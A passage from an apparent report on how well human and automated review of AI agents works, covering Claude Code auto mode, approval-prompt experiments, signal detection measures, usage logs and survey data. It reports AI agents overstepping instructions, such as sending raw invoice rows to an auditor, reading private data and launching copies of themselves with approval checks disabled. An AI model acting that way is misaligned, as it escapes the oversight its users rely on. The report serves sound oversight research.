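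In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's main point that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He also pointed out that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can cause harm, which would remove the hazard instead of relying on a human or machine to spot it.

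None of these limits seems large enough to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The trial is good evidence that Anthropic's classifier catches far more of the dangerous commands in a long run of permission prompts than people do. It is much weaker evidence about human review in general, because the testers saw only one kind of prompt.

It also doesn't test Anthropic's advice about production changes. That advice makes sense if someone who sits down to examine one important change is more careful than someone answering a fiftieth prompt. This is plausible, but the testers caught only about one command in six even when fresh.

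The biggest omission is a false-alarm rate. Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the trial, but not how many harmless ones they blocked, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### Telling good judgement from readiness to refuse

A reviewer may catch many errors because they are good at telling bad requests from sound ones, or because they are quick to refuse. *Signal detection theory* separates these two reasons. It assumes that each request raises some suspicion in the reviewer. The level of suspicion follows a bell curve for sound requests and an overlapping bell curve with a higher average for bad ones. The reviewer refuses whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold.

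The distance between the centres of the two curves is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, written d′. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) measures it in standard deviations, using the basic version of the theory, in which both curves have the same spread. An auditor can calculate it from two rates:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84, z(20%) is about −0.84 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The careful recruiter from the hiring example, with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, has a d′ of about 1.53. The colleague who refuses 15% of everything at random has a d′ of 0.

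The threshold has its own measure, the *criterion*:

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A criterion of 0 is neutral, and a positive one means that the reviewer needs more evidence before refusing. Suppose an employer tests two designs of the same approval prompt:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| d′ | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0 + 1.64 = 1.64 |
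| c | 0 | 0.82 |

Reviewers can tell good requests from bad ones about equally well with either design, and the designs differ mainly in how readily reviewers refuse. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, reviewers using Design A stop 8 of them and wrongly refuse 198 harmless requests, while those using Design B stop 5 and wrongly refuse about 50. Someone who saw only the detection rates would think Design A was far better. Whether stopping three more dangerous requests is worth wrongly refusing almost 150 more harmless ones depends on what the dangerous requests would do.

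The formula doesn't work at 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction, replacing 0 with 0.5/*n* and 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. A reviewer who catches all five planted errors would count as catching 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

Without a false-alarm rate, Anthropic's trial doesn't show how well the testers could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If they also refused 3% of harmless commands, which would match the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for ordinary use, their d′ was about 0.8, so they had some ability to spot danger. If they refused 13.6% of harmless commands too, they had no such ability. Auto mode's d′ would be about 3.6 with a false-alarm rate of 1% and about 2.1 with a rate of 20%, but at 20% developers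 would probably switch it off because it would block so many harmless commands.

### What the prompt shows

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Their experiment used requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that shows only the final step hides the reason to refuse.

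The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, gave 20 of them each version of the prompt, and asked everyone to decide on six harmless and six forbidden requests. The versions were:

- **Conventional:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact details:** the description plus the exact file, recipient and other details.
- **Full log:** the details plus the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
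- **Consequence:** the same facts as the full log, but with a statement of the combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", linked to the events that supported it.

The d′ values in this table are approximate because they come from the published totals for each group, which pool the answers of people who may have had different thresholds.

| Prompt | Forbidden requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Median time |
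|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| Consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

Reviewers with more information judged better and also refused more readily. Their criterion (the threshold for refusing) fell from about 0.75 with the conventional prompt to 0.19 with the consequence prompt, so part of the rise in detection came from a greater readiness to refuse.

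Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of organising them is less certain. After adjustment, people with the consequence prompt approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests than people with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a link across several steps, each group approved 7 of 30. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

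The consequence prompt gave participants better information but took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the conventional prompt, which would add 56 minutes to a recruiter's 200 rejections. Participants rated its workload at 43.0 on a standard scale, compared with 27.3 for the conventional prompt.

The prompt's usefulness depends on the software that writes it. The statements in the experiment were always correct, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would produce them in a real product, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

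These detection rates are much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's trial, even for the conventional prompt. But the volunteers answered only 12 requests, half of them forbidden, and reviewing was their whole task, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command while doing something else. The higher rates therefore don't show that the volunteers were better reviewers. Anyone who quotes a detection rate should also say how common the errors were.

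### Asking less often

A product can show fewer prompts if people tire of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of granting permission among 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the tasks.

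One group had to approve every action. A second group decided on the ten actions an AI model had escalated, which included all seven excessive ones. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approve everything | Model escalates | User sets rules |
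|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who saw fewer prompts were no stricter about them. In the second group, seven in ten prompts concerned an excessive action, and people approved almost half of those. The group that set its own rules did worst. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to later prompts, and they usually approved those. They felt as much in control as the other groups did.

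Yan could not establish why they said yes more often. Yan also departed from the original random assignment by later adding people to the third group only. The result was similar without the added people, with a gap of 25 points.

Some of the excessive actions make poor planted errors. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not requested but many people would welcome. Between 84% and 100% of those asked approved it. Reading private messages is a clearer error, and its approval rate was 35% in the first group and 74% in the third.

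The experiment helps explain why an automated check might work better when it blocks dangerous actions than when it refers them to a person. Anthropic's 89% refers to commands that the classifier itself stopped. If a product asked users to decide on the same commands, users would approve many of them.

### Making people think before they agree

Another approach is to keep the same number of decisions but force people to think about each one. Researchers call such designs *cognitive forcing functions*, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which were correct.

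Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with the ordinary designs replaced that ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient was 8% with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without any AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

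Over all the questions, however, the forcing designs made no significant difference, with 57% finding the right ingredient compared with 56%. If people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a fall from about 72% to about 67% on those questions. A forcing design is therefore easier to justify where accepting a bad output does more harm than rejecting a good one.

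People found the forcing designs more complex, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether an employer should choose the delay or the initial decision.

**Deciding first.** Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 participants. The designs did worst among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Time pressure may matter too. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a study in which early access to an AI model helped people think critically when they were short of time but could hinder them when they had enough. A recruiter with 200 rejections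 to review by five o'clock may have too little time to form a useful independent opinion first.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory to examine how an AI recommendation affects a person's judgement. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group had no AI help, three saw a recommendation in some form, and the fifth could explore the evidence with the AI but saw no recommendation. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

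Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the thresholds did. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw a plain recommendation. In the hiring product, withholding the score might therefore keep recruiters from rejecting candidates on less evidence, but not make them any better at spotting unfair scores.

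Benk and Miller add that experts are just as susceptible to this shift as novices. This claim goes further than their evidence, because their participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of the task. A radiologist reading scans has years of feedback that these participants lacked.

**Enforced delay.** A 30-second wait for each of the recruiter's 200 rejections would add 100 minutes. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews research in which well-framed delays helped people tell good advice from bad. It also describes a study of brief pauses in conversations with AI, in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and the burden outweighed the benefit when there was too much.

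Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent longer on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). But finding and fixing a defect takes time, so the extra minutes may have been a result of success as well as a cause. Hossain and colleagues found that people were quicker with the consequence prompt than with the full log, and approved fewer forbidden requests. Making people wait for a button to become active may not lead them to review more carefully, because they may look at their phones while they wait.

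*Who Thinks First?* uses a design that can separate the two explanations. In one version, users get access to the AI once they have engaged with the problem, and in the other, they get it after a comparable delay, whatever they have done. An employer considering an enforced delay could run the same comparison with its own reviewers.

**Written justification.** The evidence on asking for reasons is more limited. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier studies reduced overreliance by making people consider alternatives, question a recommendation or give reasons for accepting or rejecting it. It also warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several aids, including questions that prompted users to reflect on the AI's suggestions, and found that users still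 tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

The effect should also depend on which answer requires a reason. If only refusals need one, as in the workplace that Sterz and colleagues warned about, agreeing takes less effort. If only acceptances need one, refusing becomes easier, and the false-alarm rate may rise. An employer that tests a justification box should measure both rates, and compare versions that require a reason for either answer with versions that require it for only one.

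Asking reviewers to confirm that they are confident would add little. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 hidden defects they missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. It might be more useful to ask reviewers to name the evidence they looked at, such as the point in the recording that they based their decision on, because another person can check the answer.

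### Adding a second reviewer

The AI Act generally requires a second human reviewer for biometric matches. None of the experiments above tested this, but signal detection theory gives an idea of what a second reviewer could add.

Suppose two recruiters each catch 60% of mistaken rejections and refuse 10% of sound ones, and either can stop a rejection letter. If their errors are independent, both miss a mistaken rejection 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the time, so the pair catches 84%. The false-alarm rate also rises, to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and the reviewing time doubles. The pair's d′ is about 1.87, compared with 1.53 for one recruiter, so the pair is better at distinguishing mistaken rejections from sound ones, but some of the increase in catches comes from giving each case two chances to be refused.

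There is also a ceiling. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the highest possible sensitivity for a person working with an automated detector:

combined d′ ≤ √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

The same mathematics applies to two people who judge independently. For the two recruiters, the ceiling is about 2.17, and they could approach it only by weighing how sure each of them was. A simple rule that lets either of them refuse does not take this into account.

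Real reviewers rarely make independent errors, because they have had the same training and see the same misleading transcript. If the second recruiter sees the first one's answer, they may also just agree with it. Anthropic's trial shows how much overlapping errors can matter if auto mode's classifier is treated as one reviewer and the testers as the other. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have blocked 13.6% of those, or about 16, but they blocked only 6. Counting a command as stopped if either reviewer blocked it raises the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

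An employer can measure this overlap by giving both reviewers work with the same planted errors, hiding each reviewer's answers from the other, and counting the errors both miss. If that number is much higher than it would be if their misses were independent, a second reviewer with different training or different evidence should help more than one similar to the first.

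## Usage records from products in service

Most of the experiments described so far used invented tasks and lasted a few hours at most. A product in service can record for months how people respond to real requests, often with little extra work because the software already keeps logs. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex logs users' prompts, tool approval decisions and network activity, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*.

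Logs show what a reviewer did with each request, but they rarely include the right answer, which a planted-error test supplies. An auditor of the hiring product might find these entries:

| Log entry | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and refusals | How often recruiters accept proposed rejections | Most of the proposals may be sound |
| Time from opening a case to answering | Answers too fast for any real check | A case may stay open over lunch |
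| Evidence opened | Cases decided without the transcript or recording | A recruiter can play a recording and miss the fault |
| Edits | What recruiters changed | They may fix the wording of a letter and miss the unfair score |
| Disabled warnings or prompts | Cases that nobody checked in advance | Recruiters may check the results afterwards |
| Any of these over a session or a month | Possible habituation | The software or the mix of applicants may have changed |

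Signs of activity in usage records need particular caution because they can make ineffective checking look careful. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who missed hidden defects had often run tests and inspected outputs, but those checks did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects.

### Claude Code's approval records

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures in its August 2026 article on auto mode, Claude Code's automated check:

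| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 97% approved | Permission prompts |
| 39% rejected | Plans that Claude presented for approval |
| 62% | Users who had used bypass mode, which turns permission prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands |
| 25% | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode |

The figures count different things, so they can't be added together. The 62% includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command and people who never see a prompt. The 25% counts sessions, so it gives more weight to frequent users.

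An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. The refusal rate therefore fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, Claude may have made fewer bad requests, or the prompts may have covered different actions. Neither article gives the sample or the period behind its figure, so the comparison can't show why the rates differ.

The approval rate also depends on which actions the product asks about. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in manual mode runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. If it started asking about those too, users would probably approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate would rise even if nobody became less careful.

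Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through prompts reflexively. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, similarly warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. The 39% rejection rate for plans makes reflexive approval more plausible, because it shows that users do object to some of what Claude proposes. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

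Still, users may reject a plan that isn't dangerous, for example because it uses the wrong programming library, while a prompt to run a test gives them little to disagree with. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't measure how much more carefully people read plans.

### Why the approval rate proves little

Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 5 and approves the other 995, for an approval rate of 99.5%.

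The approval rate depends on the share of requests that are dangerous, *p*, as well as on the two rates that describe the reviewer:

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate]

A reviewer who approves 97% of 1,000 requests refuses 30. If 5 of the 1,000 are dangerous and the reviewer refuses all 5, the detection rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is about 2.5%. If the reviewer refuses none of the 5, the detection rate is zero and the false-alarm rate is about 3.0%. The approval rate is 97% in both cases.

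The approval rate is more informative when errors are common. If 100 of 1,000 proposed rejections in the hiring product are mistaken and a recruiter refuses only 30, the recruiter has missed at least 70 mistakes. An auditor who can estimate the system's error rate can therefore sometimes prove from the approval rate alone that oversight is weak. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that oversight is strong, because the recruiter may have refused the wrong cases.

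An automated reviewer can approve nearly all actions and still catch most of the dangerous ones. In tests that Anthropic described, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions and 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, which runs most actions in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what they can affect. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 720 needed to go outside the sandbox and would have interrupted the user in manual mode. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. The approval rate is 99.0% for the actions it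 reviewed, or 99.93% for all 10,000, so a quoted rate should specify which actions it covers.

The OpenAI reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. Both companies' systems approved a larger share of ordinary actions than the 97% that Claude Code's users approved. But in their tests, they also stopped a far larger share of dangerous actions than Anthropic's paid testers, who stopped 13.6%. The test cases differed, so these figures don't show which system is better or exactly how much better the systems are than people.

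Comparable records of human approval are harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues give no approval rate for users, and neither do Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article about the coding tool Cursor. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They also describe testing the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions and on synthetic dangerous cases, but give no detection rate.

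### When people turn the prompts off

An approval rate leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. Suppose users caught 80% of dangerous requests whenever a prompt appeared. If a quarter of sessions had no prompts and dangerous requests were spread evenly across sessions, users would catch only 60% of them overall.

Settings files can reveal less obvious gaps in oversight. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking them. Such a rule might cover only a code formatter, but one that allows every Python command is much broader because it covers any script. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have broad rules like the Python one, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

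Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python". One configuration always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with approval checks turned off.

Outside researchers can examine settings that developers publish. UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) analysed more than 18,000 configuration files from public code repositories and reported that one in five developers had let their agents take high-risk actions without human oversight. UpGuard acknowledges that people don't usually publish their local settings files, so those who did may be unusually careless. UpGuard also sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming findings.

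People who turn off approval prompts may still be supervising. According to Blockchain News, an Anthropic study published in February 2026 found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says they interrupted when something seemed unusual.

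These users may have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). An auditor who looked only at approvals would miss the interruptions. However, interrupting is a weaker safeguard for an action that takes effect immediately, such as deleting a file. The interruption rate may also be higher simply because users without approval prompts have no other way to say no while Claude is working. Some of the shift may also come from people adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences, according to the study's text as reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026).

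### Decision times

A short decision time can prove that a check didn't happen. If the sound in an applicant's recording cuts out at 3:10 and the recruiter confirms the rejection after six seconds, the recruiter can't have listened to the recording up to that point. A long decision time proves much less, because the recruiter may have been reading carefully or doing something else. Logs are more useful if they separate the time a case spent waiting from the time the recruiter had it open and was using it.

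Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, show how misleading waiting time can be. They studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed *pull requests*, or proposed changes to shared code, from AI agents. The 11,429 reviews covered about seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews:

- the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%;
- the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%;
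- the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

The last figure includes the time before anyone looked at the code, and Yu and colleagues think longer queues are a likelier explanation for it than more thorough reviewing. They also found that reviewers left 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation for these shifts. In the same repositories, the approval rate for code changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The size of the agents' code changes also stayed about the same.

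Better code could also explain much of the pattern. Companies updated the agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They argue that reviewers who had merely gained justified trust would have kept inspecting as closely as before, but they measure inspection by the number of comments. Reviewers have less to comment on when code improves, however closely they read it. Later bug reports or planted errors would help tell the two explanations apart.

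### Edits and objections

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. When users saved their changes to the project, they kept 59.4% of the code that agents had written. Users chose to leave out most of the rest.

This is ambiguous evidence of active review, because a user may discard code after finding a fault or because it was only an experiment. Keeping more code isn't a reliable sign of quality either. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, users kept 65.0% of its output, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. But an automated security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first kind of session and 0.15 in the second. The projects and developers may have differed, so the comparison doesn't prove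 that weaker review caused the vulnerabilities. It does show why an auditor shouldn't assume that someone has checked retained code.

Baumann and colleagues also found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its output in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. Users can push back this often and still approve 97% of permission prompts, because a developer may let an agent run nearly any command and then object to the result. Objecting afterwards works well when the agent has written a bad function, but is much less useful when it has deleted a database. The developers had opted in to logging and were early adopters, so other users may push back more or less often.

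### Adding the missing answers

Usage records can be evidence of effectiveness only if an auditor can tell which requests were bad. Planted errors are known to be bad in advance. Another method is to have independent experts re-examine a random sample of approved requests, but this works poorly when dangerous requests are rare. If experts check 300 approvals and find nothing dangerous, the true rate among approvals could still plausibly be as high as 1%, using the rule of thumb 3/*n*. If 5 in 1,000 requests are dangerous, the rate would be only 0.5% even if the reviewer approved everything, so the sample could not rule out such a reviewer. It would be better for the experts to concentrate on risky kinds of request, such as deletions, and report those results separately.

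Later outcomes, such as a reversed code change or a successful appeal, can also reveal missed errors. But many errors never come to light, since an applicant who was wrongly rejected, for example, may never learn about the garbled transcript. Collections of known failures leave out the cases that went well. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. Of those 105, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some overlap. The risk of automatic approval can't be calculated from these reports without knowing how many people used it safely.

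Anthropic tried to compare the outcomes of manually approved sessions and auto mode sessions in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Severe harm meant damage at least as serious as deleting rows from a live business database. Anthropic found severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

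The result fits the trial with paid testers, but the selection of sessions limits what it proves. For example, manual and auto mode could each have 10,000 sessions, 63 of them severely harmful. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of severe harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

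Users also chose their own mode, which could make manual approval look worse than it is. Those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves will use manual approval for the work most likely to cause severe harm.

Using a model to grade the sessions could also make auto mode look safer than it is. Auto mode stops actions that one model recognises as dangerous, so the harm that gets through will tend to be harm that models overlook, and the grader may overlook it too. In a separate study, Anthropic checked a model's descriptions of Claude Code sessions against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. Engineers could similarly check a sample of the harm grades against what happened to the files and databases involved.

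### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied this kind of record for much longer. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may display an alert about an allergy, an unsuitable dose or an interaction with another drug. In this field, to *override* an alert means to prescribe the drug despite it, which is closer to clicking "Allow" on a permission prompt than to refusing an AI system's output.

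Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, report that clinicians consistently override more than 90% of drug-interaction alerts. They conclude that the alerts are therefore nearly futile, but the override rate alone doesn't show this. A doctor may override an alert because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years or extra blood tests are already arranged. If only 5% of alerts called for a different prescription, a perfect doctor would override 95%. To find out whether overrides are justified, a pharmacist or another doctor has to examine the patients' records.

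Too many alerts can make doctors less attentive. Alruwaili and colleagues cite a study of British general practice in which override rates were higher where doctors received more alerts. This suggests that hospitals should remove alerts of little value, but a lower override rate afterwards wouldn't prove that doctors had become more careful. Suppose doctors override 920 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 800 alerts, 784 of which doctors had overridden. If doctors respond to the remaining 200 as before, they override 136 of them, and the override rate falls from 92% to 68%. The hospital has also lost 16 alerts that doctors acted on, some of which may have prevented harm.

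A better test is whether doctors make fewer inappropriate overrides. Alruwaili and colleagues describe a study in American hospitals in which kidney-related alerts tailored to the patient's circumstances had fewer inappropriate overrides than standard alerts. The study changed the alerts' relevance, so it supports better targeting more directly than it supports simply deleting alerts.

Some health services now try to prevent poor alerts. In New South Wales, Australia, officials responded to alert fatigue with a guideline that helps hospitals decide whether an alert should exist. In *Evaluation of a clinical decision support design guideline*, Awad, Loveday and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed the guideline's users and found that they liked it, but did not measure whether overrides or patient harm fell.

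An auditor should also keep software alerts separate from bedside monitor alarms, as Xie, Liu and He (2026) recommend in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*. A loose sensor can set off a monitor alarm, and the right response is to reattach the sensor. If such alarms were added to prescription alerts, the total would not describe either kind.

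### Browser warnings in 2013

At least one large record shows people heeding most malware and phishing warnings in ordinary use. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to users of the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, and about a quarter of Chrome's.

Firefox users continued past a third of warnings about a website's encrypted connection, while Chrome users continued past 70.2%. The two browsers presented these warnings differently, which suggests that design had a large effect. But the study did not randomly assign people to a browser, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A harmless configuration mistake can trigger these warnings, so some of the people who continued were probably right to do so.

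## Surveys, workshops and workplace studies

A log can show that a recruiter confirmed a rejection in six seconds, but not why. The recruiter may have had 200 cases to clear, or may have stopped believing that refusing to confirm a rejection changes anything. Researchers can find out by asking people how they check decisions and watching them work, though people often report more checking than they do.

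### What people say about checking

In May 2025, Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, matched to the population on age, gender, race, region and income. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. Users and non-users were about equally aware of mistakes, so most people who read a disclaimer that AI can be wrong already believe it.

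Respondents were asked an open-ended question about whether, why and how they check AI output. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 669 (about 75%) said they check at least sometimes. Those 669 people make up 45% of the whole sample, so the result does not show that three quarters of Americans check AI output. Some 13% said they always check, and 18% simply said no.

Many who checked did so because they distrusted AI or would be embarrassed to pass on a mistake. Those who didn't check often said the task was unimportant or that checking would cancel out the time saved. One person checked at first but stopped as their trust grew.

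Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when errors are hard to spot. In the hiring product, for example, a garbled transcript may look like a weak answer from the applicant.

### Why the percentages vary so much

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in the same month for *When Should I Trust This?* and got quite different figures: 94.7% verified AI answers some of the time, 3.9% never did and 1.4% always did. They asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as searching online or talking to a friend. Such a list can remind people of things they wouldn't have thought to mention when asked an open question. The sample also excluded anyone who used AI less than once a month.

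Other surveys vary even more. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of respondents said they cross-check AI output against external sources. But *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted the output without checking it, and an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users verified it. Sample size doesn't explain the spread, since random sampling error with 890 answers is only about three percentage points either way. Leading questions, and respondents who give answers that make them look good, can bias the results of even a large survey.

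Observed behaviour gives lower figures than most of these surveys. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform, yet satisfaction stayed high. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. These figures don't capture all checking either, since people can check an answer without touching its references, but they are consistent with the gap between reported and tracked source-reading in the earlier experiment on medical questions.

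### The wording people prefer

Kelley and colleagues also tested possible notices with a highlighter exercise. Respondents read short statements that might appear beside an AI's answer and longer explanations that might appear in a blog post. They could mark any words as liked or helpful, or as disliked or unhelpful. The researchers calculated the ratio of positive to negative marks for each phrase.

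In one short notice, the ratio of positive to negative marks was 4.0 for "Verify the results" but only 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". Kelley and colleagues say respondents disliked general reminders of this kind. That is a little strong for this phrase, which more people marked positively than negatively. Some phrases in the longer explanations did get more negative marks than positive ones.

The researchers recommend giving users specific advice on how to check answers rather than repeating vague warnings. Several respondents wanted more detail than "verify", including how to check quickly and which kinds of answer are most often wrong.

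Three of the five authors work for Google, which sells generative AI products. Some of their other advice would also serve a seller's interests, such as reminding users that the models keep improving. Respondents liked that message, but it could make them check less.

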